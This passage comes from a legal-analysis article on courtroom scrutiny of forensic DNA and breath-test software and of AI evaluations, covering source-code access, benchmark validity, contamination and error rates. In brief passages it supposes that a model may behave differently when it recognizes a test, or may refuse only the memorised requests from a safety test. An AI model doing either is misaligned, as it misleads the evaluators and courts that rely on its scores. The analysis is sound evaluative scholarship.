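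One fault was real. Under one version of the software, a driver who blew very hard had to supply about 1.8 liters of breath instead of 1.1 for the machine to accept the sample. Otherwise it reported a "deficient sample", and the police could charge the driver with refusing the test. Staff at the state crime laboratory had been discussing the fault with the manufacturer since 2006 and confirmed it by testing the machine, so it would have become known without the source code.

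In June 2012 the supreme court upheld the trial judge's rulings, with three justices dissenting. Numerical results remained admissible, but prosecutors could use a "deficient sample" report only with other evidence that the software had not caused it. The court also upheld a ban on raising the alleged code defects at individual trials where the machine had given a numerical result. Those drivers therefore could not use the alleged defects to challenge either the admissibility or the weight of their results, whereas the Third Circuit in *Anderson* said that a jury could hear about any flaws.

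### An undisclosed change in New York's DNA software

FST, a DNA tool built by the New York City medical examiner's office, was used in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For years the office refused to let defense experts see the code, even under a protective order, in which a judge limits who may see material and how they may use it.

That changed with the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in the Bronx apartment where he was staying. FST gave a ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant, at least for a Daubert hearing, and required the laboratory to produce it under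 a protective order.

The defense experts found a function that did not appear in the published descriptions of FST or in the sworn testimony about it. The function dropped a locus from the calculation whenever the alleles seen there made up at least 97 percent of those in any one of four reference populations. The office had changed the program in 2011, soon after putting it into use, without telling the state commission that had approved it. An assistant director said in a 2017 affidavit that the change had not affected the program's methodology.

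Dropping a locus can hurt an innocent defendant. If the alleles found in a sample at one locus make up 97 percent of the population's alleles there, the locus is little evidence for or against most people. But someone who carries one of the rare alleles missing from the sample probably did not contribute to it, so the locus is strong evidence in that person's favor. Suppose nine loci each give a ratio of 3 and a tenth gives 0.01. Multiplied together, the ten ratios give about 197. Without the tenth locus, the result is 19,683, which moves it from "strong" to "very strong" support on the office's own scale.

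Caproni later lifted her order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. That allowed Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), to measure the function's effect. They ran FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the office's validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 23.7 percent. They compared 40 of the affected mixtures with the profiles of 700 people who had not contributed to them, and found that the function skewed results toward including those people. They found no sign that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants, and attributed the skew to a sloppy fix for an earlier problem.

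The office could have caught the effect without reading the code, by rerunning its validation mixtures after the change and comparing the new ratios with the old. An outsider who had only the changed program could not have made that comparison. The ratios would have looked plausible, and because a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against, the outsider could not have told from them that data was missing.

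### How the STRmix errors came to light

The best-known ruling in favor of disclosure, the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), cited FST and STRmix as cautionary examples. The court wrote that independent analysts had reviewed STRmix's code in 2015 and found that the program had produced false results in 60 cases in Queensland, Australia.

The program's developers disputed almost every part of that account. According to STRmix (2021), laboratory analysts discovered the error while using the program, and it affected only some of the 60 cases. The Queensland laboratory amended 24 statements, all before the cases were heard, and the changes to the ratios were minor. In some of the reissued statements the ratio did not change, because Australian laboratories cap the ratios they report at 100 billion. The error had occurred in 22 of more than 20,000 cases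 checked in South Australia and New Zealand.

STRmix's developers have an obvious interest in this version. But the New Jersey Appellate Division conceded elsewhere in the same opinion that testing had revealed the STRmix errors before anyone spotted them in the code. The court also misdescribed *Chun*. It credited "outside objective analysis" with finding significant errors in the Alcotest, but the manufacturer's expert found the one error that mattered.

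The developers' record of 14 errors found in their program after release is useful evidence about methods of checking. Users or the developers noticed three of them because a result looked odd. The other eleven were found when someone calculated the program's intermediate results separately and compared the figures. Outside experts had inspected the code three times, and STRmix acknowledged that some of the errors were present then and that no inspection caught them.

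### Which faults each check finds

If a breath-testing machine has a fault that adds 10 percent to every reading, a tester who feeds it a solution with a true value of 0.100 will see 0.110 on the first try.

The second is the Alcotest's memory error. A solution of known strength gives steady readings, so the machine does not need a third sample, and it could pass a thousand such tests without revealing the error. Trials on people who had been drinking would be more likely to reveal it. If 5 percent of them needed a third breath and the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest in a sixth of those cases (a guess), the error would affect about 1 test in 120. A study of 100 people would still have about a 43 percent chance of missing it.

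A program that is right for two similar inputs can be wrong for one between them, because a single condition in the code may make the program handle that input differently. By contrast, a bridge that carries 10 tons and 20 tons will almost certainly carry 15. Jeanna Matthews, one of Anderson's experts, and Mats Heimdahl, another computer scientist, made this point about TrueAllele in a brief to the court in *Pickett*.

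FST's undisclosed function was a different problem. It ran often, on nearly a quarter of the test mixtures, but a tester had nothing to compare its results with. Someone who reads the code can see both kinds of fault, however seldom the program reaches them, but can also miss them, as the experts in *Chun* and the three STRmix inspections sometimes did. It is also hard to tell from the code how much a fault matters. The defense experts who read FST's code could show that it was capable of dropping helpful data, but not how often it did. Matthews and colleagues showed that by running a working copy. In the most informative review, someone reads the code for anything suspicious, then runs the program on inputs chosen to trigger it.

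### Access granted: Pickett and Ellis

The defense in *Pickett* asked for TrueAllele's source code and development records. Police in Jersey City had arrested Corey Pickett after a 2017 shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl, and TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. The defense made its request after Perlin had testified for two days at a *Frye* hearing, before cross-examining him.

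Cybergenetics first offered to let a defense expert inspect the code on a stand-alone computer, under video surveillance and with a company representative present. The expert could take notes only by hand, and any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. By Perlin's own estimate, a person reading ten of the program's 170,000 lines an hour would need about eight and a half years. The company later dropped some conditions but kept the penalty and the requirement that notes be handwritten. Nathaniel Adams, a defense expert in this case and in *Anderson*, objected that he could not run the code or consult specialists in other fields by email.

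The appeals court ordered full access under a protective order that the trial judge would draft. To get such access, a defendant must first show a particular need. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how a protective order could safeguard the company's property, and any other circumstances particular to the case. Adams's 24-page declaration met that burden. The court noted that Northern California's model protective order for patent cases, which often involve far higher commercial stakes, has no automatic financial penalty and allows experts to print parts of the code.

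The court's best argument started from the fact that DNA software's likelihood ratios can't be checked against a true value. A laboratory can check a breath test against a blood sample, but the court thought the closest substitute for DNA software was to examine whether the code does what the science requires. Tests on mixtures with known contributors show whether the program's ratio correctly favors including or excluding a person, but they are much less help in checking the size of the ratio, which is what a jury hears.

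A few weeks later, a federal judge in Pittsburgh also ordered disclosure, in *United States v. Ellis*. Prosecutors said a gun found in a car carried Lafon Ellis's DNA, and TrueAllele had given a likelihood ratio of 21.4 trillion. Defense teams in both cases were first offered the code on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes, but later won a copy they could run, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*.

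*Ellis* ended in a guilty plea, so no appeals court reviewed the order. One of the experts who had examined the code there later testified for Hunter Anderson. He did not point to any fault from that review, though he said he would have liked more access. Because of the protective order in *Ellis*, the public cannot tell whether he found nothing or was not free to say. The public learned what was in FST's code only because a news organization went to court to have the protective order on that code lifted.

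### Access refused: Anderson

Bove began from the purpose of the testability factor, which is to establish whether the method can be tested objectively. The defense had the algorithm, or mathematical method, and he described the code as "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" for carrying it out. The government had also offered the defense a computer running TrueAllele, along with the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. It had turned over testing records for the program's two main parts and a log of code changes, including bug fixes. Anderson's experts could therefore try to prove the program wrong.

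Others had already tested TrueAllele. The government pointed to 42 validation studies and to the results from five unrelated programs. The defense cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about a thousand errors in a program of TrueAllele's size. But it did not link any of those errors to Anderson's result.

Bove said that he took the remaining concern, fairness, seriously, but that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". Other rules require prosecutors to hand over material about their experts and any evidence that favors the defense, and a judge can exclude an expert who stonewalls on cross-examination. Given these protections and what the government had already disclosed, he refused to allow what he called a fishing expedition through the code.

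The offer of a working program is the strongest part of this reasoning. A defendant who declines to run tests has little ground to complain that the program is untestable. The claim that the code just carries out a known algorithm is weaker, because it assumes the answer to the second of the advisory council's questions. FST also had a published method, but its code did something else. A change log helps only if the programmers recorded every change that mattered. Bove suggested that the defense could have compared the log with the code of the five other programs, but another company's code cannot show whether TrueAllele's code does what Perlin says it does.

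It is also somewhat circular to ask a defendant to name an error before seeing the source code that would reveal it. This did less harm in *Anderson* than it might elsewhere, because one of the defense experts had already seen TrueAllele's code and Anderson never asked for relief from the *Ellis* order. A defendant whose experts had never seen the code would have a stronger objection.

Most judges have reached Bove's result. *TrueAllele Source Code*, a list kept by the company Cybergenetics, covers 24 state cases. Disclosure orders stood in only two of them, *Pickett* and a Virginia case in which nobody moved to quash the request. A California trial judge also granted access, but an appeals court overturned that decision. In the most recent entry, from February 2026, a Georgia court refused access.

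### The trade-secret argument

Perlin told the court in *Pickett* that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that his source code would be valuable to them. His company's patents do not reveal the code. In *Foley*, a Pennsylvania court accepted a similar argument in 2012, reasoning that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were available for free. But letting a defense expert read the code under a court order does not make the program free to anyone else.

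Siems and colleagues questioned whether secrecy serves its usual purposes for this software. Trade-secret law punishes theft and spying, and a court-ordered disclosure is neither. Secrecy can also encourage innovation by stopping rivals from copying, but in this market a rival could not catch up with an established company just by seeing its code. Police laboratories buy software that courts have already admitted, and each favorable ruling makes the next one easier to win. Siems and colleagues also argued that secrecy makes the market work worse by limiting scrutiny from defendants. The laboratories buy on the public's behalf but gain more from solving cases than from avoiding wrongful convictions, and defendants' scrutiny is one of the few things that corrects for this.

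The argument about market lead is less convincing for a small newcomer whose only asset is its code. STRmix is probably better evidence, because its developers offer the code to defense experts who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the program remains a market leader. New Jersey's attorney general, who opposed the order in *Pickett*, conceded at oral argument that disclosure would not prejudice the state. A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 and again in 2021 would have ended the use of trade-secret privilege to withhold evidence in federal criminal cases.

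### What an opponent of an AI evaluation would need to see

The DNA cases do not apply directly to AI models, because reading a model is a poor way to find out what it does. Its behavior depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and no expert can read those as instructions. An opposing party would learn more from the materials needed to repeat the evaluation and check the scoring. No court appears to have listed these materials, so the list below is an inference from the software cases.

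| Material | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, including any filters | The testers examined a different system from the one in dispute |
| System prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) | The instructions led the model to refuse, or customers' copies had different ones |
| All the tasks, including those the testers dropped | Some tasks were broken, or the testers removed awkward results |
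| Elicitation: prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts | The model had too little help to show what it could do |
| Sampling settings, which control the randomness of answers | A lucky or unlucky run stands in for typical behavior |
| Grader and its instructions | The grader marked right answers wrong, or its rules changed partway through |
| Full transcripts of every attempt | Crashes, refusals and answers copied from elsewhere count in the score |

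A party challenging an AI evaluation could use the defense's list of requests in *Pickett* almost word for word. For each validation study, the defense asked for the inputs and settings, the raw output, records of unexpected results and crashes, the software version, and correspondence about the study's design.

Transcripts would often matter most. Suppose they show that the model in the earlier example, which completed 12 of 200 hacking tasks, refused to attempt 90 of them. It then completed 12 of the 110 it tried, or about 11 percent, and the refusals are evidence of its willingness but tell us almost nothing about its ability. Neither the score nor the grader's code would show this. Like the intermediate results that exposed most of the STRmix errors, transcripts let an outsider check the steps as well as the total.

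A judge who followed *Anderson* might think it enough that the opponent can run the same tasks on the same model. That would be a fair test if the developer still offers that version, with the same system prompt and tools, and if the model does not behave differently when it recognizes a test. But developers retire models, and an opponent who can reach only the successor is testing a different model. An outsider can check the scores if the tasks have definite answers, as arithmetic problems do. But if the grader had to judge how dangerous an answer was, the score is more like a likelihood ratio, with no true value to compare it with, and the argument from *Pickett* for seeing how the score was produced is stronger.

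Evaluators have their own reasons for secrecy. If test questions become public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test is then no longer a valid measure. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous to publish. Because both concerns are about public release, a protective order can deal with them in most cases, though a judge might reasonably insist on supervised inspection for the most dangerous material. The drawback of these restrictions, as in *Ellis*, is that a fault an expert finds in one case may stay hidden from everyone else who relies on the same test.

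The nearest existing practice comes from copyright litigation. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan over ChatGPT's use of their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. That November she ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the November order in January 2026.

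Part of that dispute is about elicitation, because OpenAI had accused the Times of using contrived prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. A large sample of ordinary conversations can help show whether ChatGPT also reproduces them when users aren't trying to make it do so. The orders also show how much more a civil litigant can obtain than most of the defendants who asked for TrueAllele's code. They applied the civil discovery rules on relevance and burden, and did not decide whether any test was reliable under Rule 702. But the transcripts of a 200-task evaluation would be a tiny fraction of what OpenAI had to produce, and a developer that relied on such an evaluation in a civil suit would find it hard to argue that producing them was too burdensome.

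## Whether the method was tested on cases like this one

A method can work on most samples and still be unproven for the one in court. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said that expert testimony must "fit" the dispute, meaning it must help the jury decide a fact that matters. For example, testimony about the moon's phases can help prove that a night was dark, but not that someone acted irrationally that night, unless there is good evidence that a full moon has that effect. Rule 702(d) also requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case.

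Suppose a laboratory has tested a DNA program only on mixtures from three people. Its results are relevant in a gun case, because the jury needs to know whose DNA is on the gun. But if six people touched the gun, the laboratory has no evidence that the program works on that sample. Disputes over DNA software have mostly been about whether the program works on samples like the one in the case. AI evaluations raise this problem too, and their scores may also have little to do with the fact in dispute.

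### The range PCAST accepted

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) tried to identify the kinds of samples for which DNA software had been shown to be reliable. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan quoted the council's conclusion that STRmix and TrueAllele appeared reliable for mixtures of three people, if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA and the sample was large enough for the method. The council expected this range to grow as laboratories published more studies. In 2017, it advised judges to check that the published studies covered samples like the one in their case.

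STRmix's developers responded in 2018 with a study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 forensic laboratories. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), Judge Curiel read the study as extending the range to mixtures with five contributors, if the suspect supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. The Sixth Circuit had earlier read it as also covering people who supplied only a small percentage.

The study also found that analysts, who have to supply the number of contributors, often got it wrong for larger mixtures. They were right for 98 percent of the three-person mixtures but wrong for 64 percent of the five-person mixtures and every six-person one, always by counting too few people.

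### United States v. Gissantaner

On September 25, 2015, Daniel Gissantaner argued with his neighbors about parking in a shared driveway, and one of them told a 911 dispatcher that Gissantaner had a gun. Police found a pistol in his house, in a locked chest that belonged to another resident, Cory Patton, who had the only key. Patton said at one point that he had taken the gun from Gissantaner and at another that he had found it on the kitchen counter. Gissantaner had a felony record and faced at least 15 years in prison for possessing the gun. The case against him rested almost entirely on DNA.

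The Michigan State Police laboratory judged that the DNA on the gun came from three people. STRmix estimated their shares at 68, 25 and 7 percent. It gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million for Gissantaner as a contributor and matched him to the 7 percent share, which was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, the amount in eight or nine cells. The laboratory had been using STRmix in casework for a little over three months.

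Judge Janet Neff appointed two experts. Michael Coble, of the University of North Texas, thought the laboratory had applied STRmix properly. Dan Krane, of Wright State University, thought the sample fell below the range in which the laboratory had validated STRmix. Prosecutors then produced tables of further test mixtures, some with even smaller shares. Krane objected that the tables left out the ratios STRmix had given for those mixtures and how often it had wrongly included someone. He said the court needed to know "the limits beyond which we should be suspect of STRmix results".

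Neff excluded the evidence in October 2019. She agreed that STRmix was useful and had some general acceptance, especially for simpler mixtures. But she found that the laboratory had not adequately tested it on a sample this small and complex, and noted that 7 percent was well short of PCAST's 20 percent.

The Sixth Circuit reversed in March 2021. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Judge Sutton (2021) considered separately whether the method was reliable and whether the laboratory had applied it reliably, and answered yes to both. On the second question, he relied on the laboratory's own tests. In one mixture of known composition, a contributor had supplied 3.2 percent of the DNA, or 32 picograms, and both figures were lower than Gissantaner's. The FBI had also tested below Gissantaner's levels. Sutton thought Neff was really objecting to how the laboratory had presented its results, and wrote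 that "Rule 702 does not require unstinting perfection in presenting test results." She had also turned down the government's offer of more data. Krane was less independent than she had assumed, because he was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's expert.

Sutton was also puzzled that anyone would trust STRmix's estimate that the share was 7 percent but distrust its results for shares that small. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because STRmix could correctly show that a share is small and still be unreliable at analyzing it.

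Sutton was right that the laboratory had tested smaller shares, but its tables gave no ratios or false-positive rates for those mixtures, so they don't show whether the program passed. The laboratory's summary did say that STRmix generally gave "significant" ratios to known contributors and improbable ones to known non-contributors. The studies by the FBI and the 31 laboratories are better evidence that STRmix can handle small shares, but weaker evidence of how well this laboratory used it. Sutton said that if the laboratory had no false-positive rates for its tests, the defense could raise that on cross-examination. Since the 2023 amendment, a judge would first have to find from the other evidence that the laboratory had more likely than not applied the program reliably. Sutton also quoted PCAST's praise for this kind of software without mentioning PCAST's 20 percent limit.

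His opinion has still been influential. When the Third Circuit upheld the use of TrueAllele in *Anderson*, it agreed with "substantially all" of his points.

### Two samples that probably had too many contributors

Judge Orrick (2019) excluded DNA evidence from a murder trial in *United States v. Williams*, a few months before Neff's ruling. Someone had shot two men in a rental car in 2008, and prosecutors said Reginald Elmore's DNA was on a door handle. A laboratory, the Serological Research Institute, analyzed the sample with a program, Bullet, that the laboratory had validated for samples with two to four contributors. Its analyst assumed there were four contributors and got a likelihood ratio of at least 270,000.

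The laboratory's director had reported in 2012 that at least five people's DNA was on the same handle, though he later said he had probably made a mistake. When the laboratory tested its DNA kit on known five-person mixtures, every one looked like a mixture of four people or fewer. The analyst said that the laboratory often used DNA from employees and friends in such tests, and that the people in these mixtures happened to share alleles. Orrick answered that the same coincidence could happen in a real case.

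The analyst had also run Bullet assuming five contributors, which gave a ratio of roughly 60,000. That is still strong evidence, but Orrick refused to consider it because the laboratory had never validated the program for five. If the laboratory had done so, he wrote, he might have let the jury hear both ratios.

*Ortiz* concerned a handgun that San Diego police found in a car in 2020. The police laboratory's analyst decided that five people had contributed to the DNA on the gun, and STRmix gave a ratio of 542 million for Francisco Ortiz, one of the passengers. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors, and under its manual six-person samples were unsuitable for comparison.

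Krane, testifying for Ortiz, counted twelve peaks at several loci, which would mean at least six people if all the peaks were real. The analyst dismissed two of the peaks as errors of the testing process. But nobody had told the analyst that the driver and her mother had also been in the car. A mother and daughter share at least one allele at every locus, so even ten visible peaks could hide an eleventh allele. The sample was also smaller than the recommended minimum, and each of three runs had used up some of it.

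Prosecutors argued that the number of contributors hardly mattered, because counting too few usually makes STRmix's results more conservative. Curiel found no study that had examined this for six-person mixtures, and held that the gap between the existing data and the prosecution's claim was too wide under *Joiner*. The laboratory's own tests on five-person mixtures had produced some false inclusions when analysts counted too few people. Curiel also cited the laboratory's manual, under which the laboratory refused to run six-person samples as five-person ones, although it could have done so if the number did not matter.

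The prosecution's argument had some force, because the highest false ratio in those tests was 539, about a millionth of the figure for Ortiz. But the prosecution had to show that the comparison held for six people, and it had no data to show this.

These rulings can be reconciled with the Sixth Circuit's. Prosecutors in *Gissantaner* could point to tests on smaller shares than the defendant's, while those in *Williams* and *Ortiz* could not show that the sample was within the tested range. Curiel accepted Sutton's view that juries should usually resolve disputes about a method's accuracy, but he and Orrick made an exception for an input on which the entire calculation depends.

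### Whether an AI score measures what its name suggests

Applying these rulings to AI evaluations is again an inference. Under the committee note to proposed Rule 707, judges would ask a similar question about AI output. A judge following *Ortiz* would ask how closely the evaluation resembled the events in the lawsuit, starting with whether it measured the right thing.

Many published benchmarks would have trouble at this first step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 papers at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut the initial set to 2,189, and an AI model screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts then made the final selection and recorded what each paper claimed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them.

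About 78 percent of the papers defined the quality they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took all their tasks from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27 percent took some of their tasks that way, much as the laboratory in *Williams* relied on its employees and friends. Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

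Test questions taken from convenient sources can skew results in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on those questions is weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, and those may be the ones most likely to appear in a lawsuit.

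A more direct check is whether tests with the same label agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results. Two good tests of the same quality should rank the models in roughly the same order. But for safety qualities such as bias and refusal of harmful requests, the correlation between two tests with the same label was often close to zero or negative.

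Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. By contrast, a test of how often models refuse harmless requests clearly measured something different from general ability.

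Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof that the safety tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several different things. If it does, a company that offers one good bias score as proof that its hiring assistant treats applicants fairly still has to show that it tested for the kind of bias in dispute.

### Leaked tasks and wrong marks

A test can measure the right quality and still give a misleading score. One common cause is contamination, meaning the model's training data included the test's tasks or answers. Another is a grader that marks correct answers wrong.

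SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It gives a model real bug reports from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests to check whether the model's changes fix each bug. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software developers had screened out faulty tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the company said that models had seen some of the tasks in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

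These two faults push a score in opposite directions, so the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the tests for 20 of 100 problems reject every correct solution except the original programmer's. A model that can solve 76 percent of new problems, and has seen none of these, will score about 61. A model that can solve only 60 percent of new problems, but remembers the original solutions to 25 of these, will also score about 61, because it passes those 25, including the ones with faulty tests, and about 36 of the other 75. Both figures assume that the faulty tests and the remembered solutions are spread evenly. An expert would be wrong to conclude from these scores that the two models were equally capable.

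Contamination could also make a model look safer than it is. If developers train a model to refuse the exact requests in a public safety test, it may refuse those and comply with similar ones. An opponent could check by writing new tasks of the same kind and comparing the scores. Researchers did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and models did significantly worse on the new questions. Bean and colleagues advise test makers to keep some tasks secret for this purpose, and a party that had done so would be prepared to answer the challenge in court.

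### Test conditions and real use

The conditions of a test can change its result. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, a large benchmarking project that showed models several worked examples before each question, while their own prompts had none. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks but hardly at all on four that required short answers in a fixed form. The average correlation on those four was 0.25, probably because some models did not know what form the answer should take. The comparison shows that a test of reading or arithmetic can end up measuring formatting instead, but it covered only three models, so it is weak evidence of how large such effects usually are.

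How much help testers should give the model depends on what the party wants to prove. If the issue is whether a model could have helped a determined attacker, testers should give it good tools and many attempts, because an attacker would. In one project Bean and colleagues describe, repeated trials showed that models could complete certain tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any given try. If the issue is what a model usually tells ordinary customers, testers should write as customers do, and success on one try in a hundred matters much less.

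People also use models as part of a larger process. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan white paper, notes that a model's output may be one piece of evidence among many, or a draft that a person then corrects. Doctors using a summarizing tool might catch most of its mistakes, or they might be too busy to check, so the model's error rate alone would not show whether patients were at risk. The white paper recommends studies in which professionals use a model in their normal work, or see its output without acting on it.

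### Which version the testers examined

Courts in DNA cases already pay some attention to version numbers. Neff noted that the evidence before her concerned STRmix 2.3.07 and that later versions might behave differently. In *State v. Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court of New Jersey named versions 2.5.11 and 2.8.0 in its order refusing to exclude STRmix results. STRmix's co-developer, John Buckleton, testified in *Gissantaner* that the program's core had changed very little between versions, which is a reason to accept older studies as evidence about newer releases.

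That argument would be harder to make for a chatbot, because its developer can change the model, instructions and filters while keeping the product's name. The proponent would need records showing which versions of these were in use on the relevant dates. If the testers examined a different version of the chatbot, they could run the same tasks on both and see whether the results match. If the older version no longer exists, the expert needs some other reason to think the change did not matter.

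### Single questions and a month of conversation

A hypothetical lawsuit concerns a man who talked to a chatbot every day for a month while his mental health declined, and then seriously injured himself. His family says the chatbot encouraged him. The developer's expert gave the chatbot 2,000 single messages from people in distress, each in a new conversation, and it answered 99 percent of them safely. The expert concludes that the product was safe for someone who used it as this man did.

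The test would fit a case about one bad answer to one question. The first difficulty here is that the chatbot answered the man many times. If he sent ten messages a day about his distress for 30 days, it answered 300 of them. At a failure rate of 1 percent, we would expect about three unsafe answers, and the chance of at least one is about 95 percent.

That calculation assumes that the chatbot fails as often on day 30 as on day 1, and the expert cannot tell from the data whether it does. By day 30, each answer depends on what he and the chatbot have already said, and perhaps on notes the chatbot has stored about him. The chatbot might have become more careful as the signs of danger added up, or it might have started agreeing with him. The analytical gap is that the expert tested first messages but gave an opinion about a month of conversation. Similarly, the prosecutors in *Ortiz* used studies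 of smaller mixtures to defend a result from a larger one. Most published benchmarks would not help either. For example, Desai and colleagues left out every test that needed more than one exchange, to save computing.

A judge might also ask what the developer does in practice. If the developer tests long conversations before releasing a model, or its staff have written that single-message scores do not predict behavior in long conversations, those facts would count against the expert, as the laboratory's manual did in *Ortiz*.

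To close the gap, the developer would have to test conversations of different lengths, from one message to several hundred, on the version the man used, with the same instructions and memory. People or another AI model could play users whose condition worsens over time. Clinicians could then grade the answers without knowing how far into the conversation each one came. The most important result would be how the failure rate changes with length, because it would show the length beyond which the evidence no longer supports a claim of safety. Krane wanted to know the equivalent limit for STRmix. The testers should also compare the simulated conversations with real ones, stripped of identifying details, because simulated users may be easier to handle than people in a crisis.

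If the failure rate stayed flat up to several hundred messages, the expert could reasonably testify about how the chatbot behaves over a month. The study would still not show how a month of its answers affects a vulnerable person. Researchers would have to follow actual users over time to learn that.

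## Error rates

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider a technique's "known or potential" rate of error. The rate is known if someone has run the technique on samples with known answers and counted the mistakes, and potential if someone could do so. The Court set no maximum rate. In *Anderson*, Bove asked only whether TrueAllele's error rates could be calculated and whether they were low.

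A ratio above 1 for someone who left no DNA in the sample is a false positive, and a ratio below 1 for someone who did is a false negative. The Third Circuit focuses on false positives, which makes sense when prosecutors offer the evidence, because a false positive can help convict an innocent person.

In *United States v. Mills*, a murder case in Washington, D.C., the defense, rather than the prosecution, wanted to use TrueAllele. It sought to show that Ravel Mills's DNA was not on a gun or its magazine, and prosecutors objected that the program often missed people who had left only a little DNA. In July 2023, TrueAllele's founder replied in *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin (US v. Mills)*, for which he reran the validation data that prosecutors had relied on, using a newer version of the software. The newer version wrongly excluded 7 of the 20 contributors who had supplied between 1 and 5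 percent of the DNA in a test mixture, and none of the 17 who had supplied between 5 and 10 percent. The smallest contributor supplied about 5.9 percent of the DNA on the gun and about 2.4 percent on the magazine.

An AI developer that offers a test to show its model is safe is in the same position as Mills's lawyers, so the important error rate is how often the test misses harmful behavior. If a plaintiff offers a test to show that the model is dangerous, false alarms matter more. No court appears to have applied this factor to an AI evaluation, so this application and those below are inferences.

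### The Virginia study

The government's main evidence on error rates in *Anderson* was *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014). Virginia's forensic laboratory had adopted stricter rules for reading mixtures by hand, and in 2011 it identified 375 criminal cases in which the new rules gave an inconclusive or weaker result. It sent Cybergenetics data from 144 cases, and the company reported on 92 items from 72 of them. TrueAllele made 111 comparisons between these items and known people and found 101 matches.

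To count false positives, the researchers compared each of the 101 genotypes that TrueAllele had inferred for the matching contributors with 30,000 artificial DNA profiles, 10,000 for each of three ethnic populations. A computer had generated these profiles by drawing alleles at random according to how common they are. Any ratio above 1 counted as a false positive.

| Likelihood ratio | False positives in 3.03 million comparisons |
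|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 |
| 10 to 100 | 28 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 |
| Above 10,000 | 0 |

The total of 133 is about 0.0044 percent, which the study reported as under 0.005 percent. The highest false ratio was about 6,000. Brann quoted Perlin's testimony that the rate for ratios between 100 and 10,000 was one in a million, "or point 00001 percent". But one in a million is 0.0001 percent, and the study's table gives five in about three million.

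These counts are good evidence that TrueAllele rarely links a random stranger to a genotype it has inferred, but weaker evidence that the genotype is correct. The mixtures came from real cases, so nobody knew for certain who had contributed to them. If the program had inferred a wrong but distinctive genotype, nearly all the artificial profiles would still have failed to match it, and the study would have recorded no error. The profiles also represented unrelated people, whereas a suspect's brother would share many of the suspect's alleles. And because a computer generated the profiles, the counts exclude errors caused by a laboratory mislabeling or contaminating a sample.

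At the hearing, Perlin estimated that people who compare DNA by hand make mistakes 2 to 6 percent of the time. The Virginia study uses a much lower figure, 0.05 percent, but that is for two analysts checking easy, single-person samples. A fair comparison would give people and software the same mixtures and non-contributors. Perlin and colleagues compared TrueAllele with two manual methods on the same evidence, but they measured how strong the matches were, not how often each method included the wrong person.

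Differences between samples also make it hard to compare programs. In *Gissantaner*, the Sixth Circuit relied on a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 percent of 300,000 people who had not contributed to a mixture. That leaves a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent, about 200 times the Virginia figure. STRmix may be worse at excluding people, or its study may have used harder mixtures.

### One in 146 trillion

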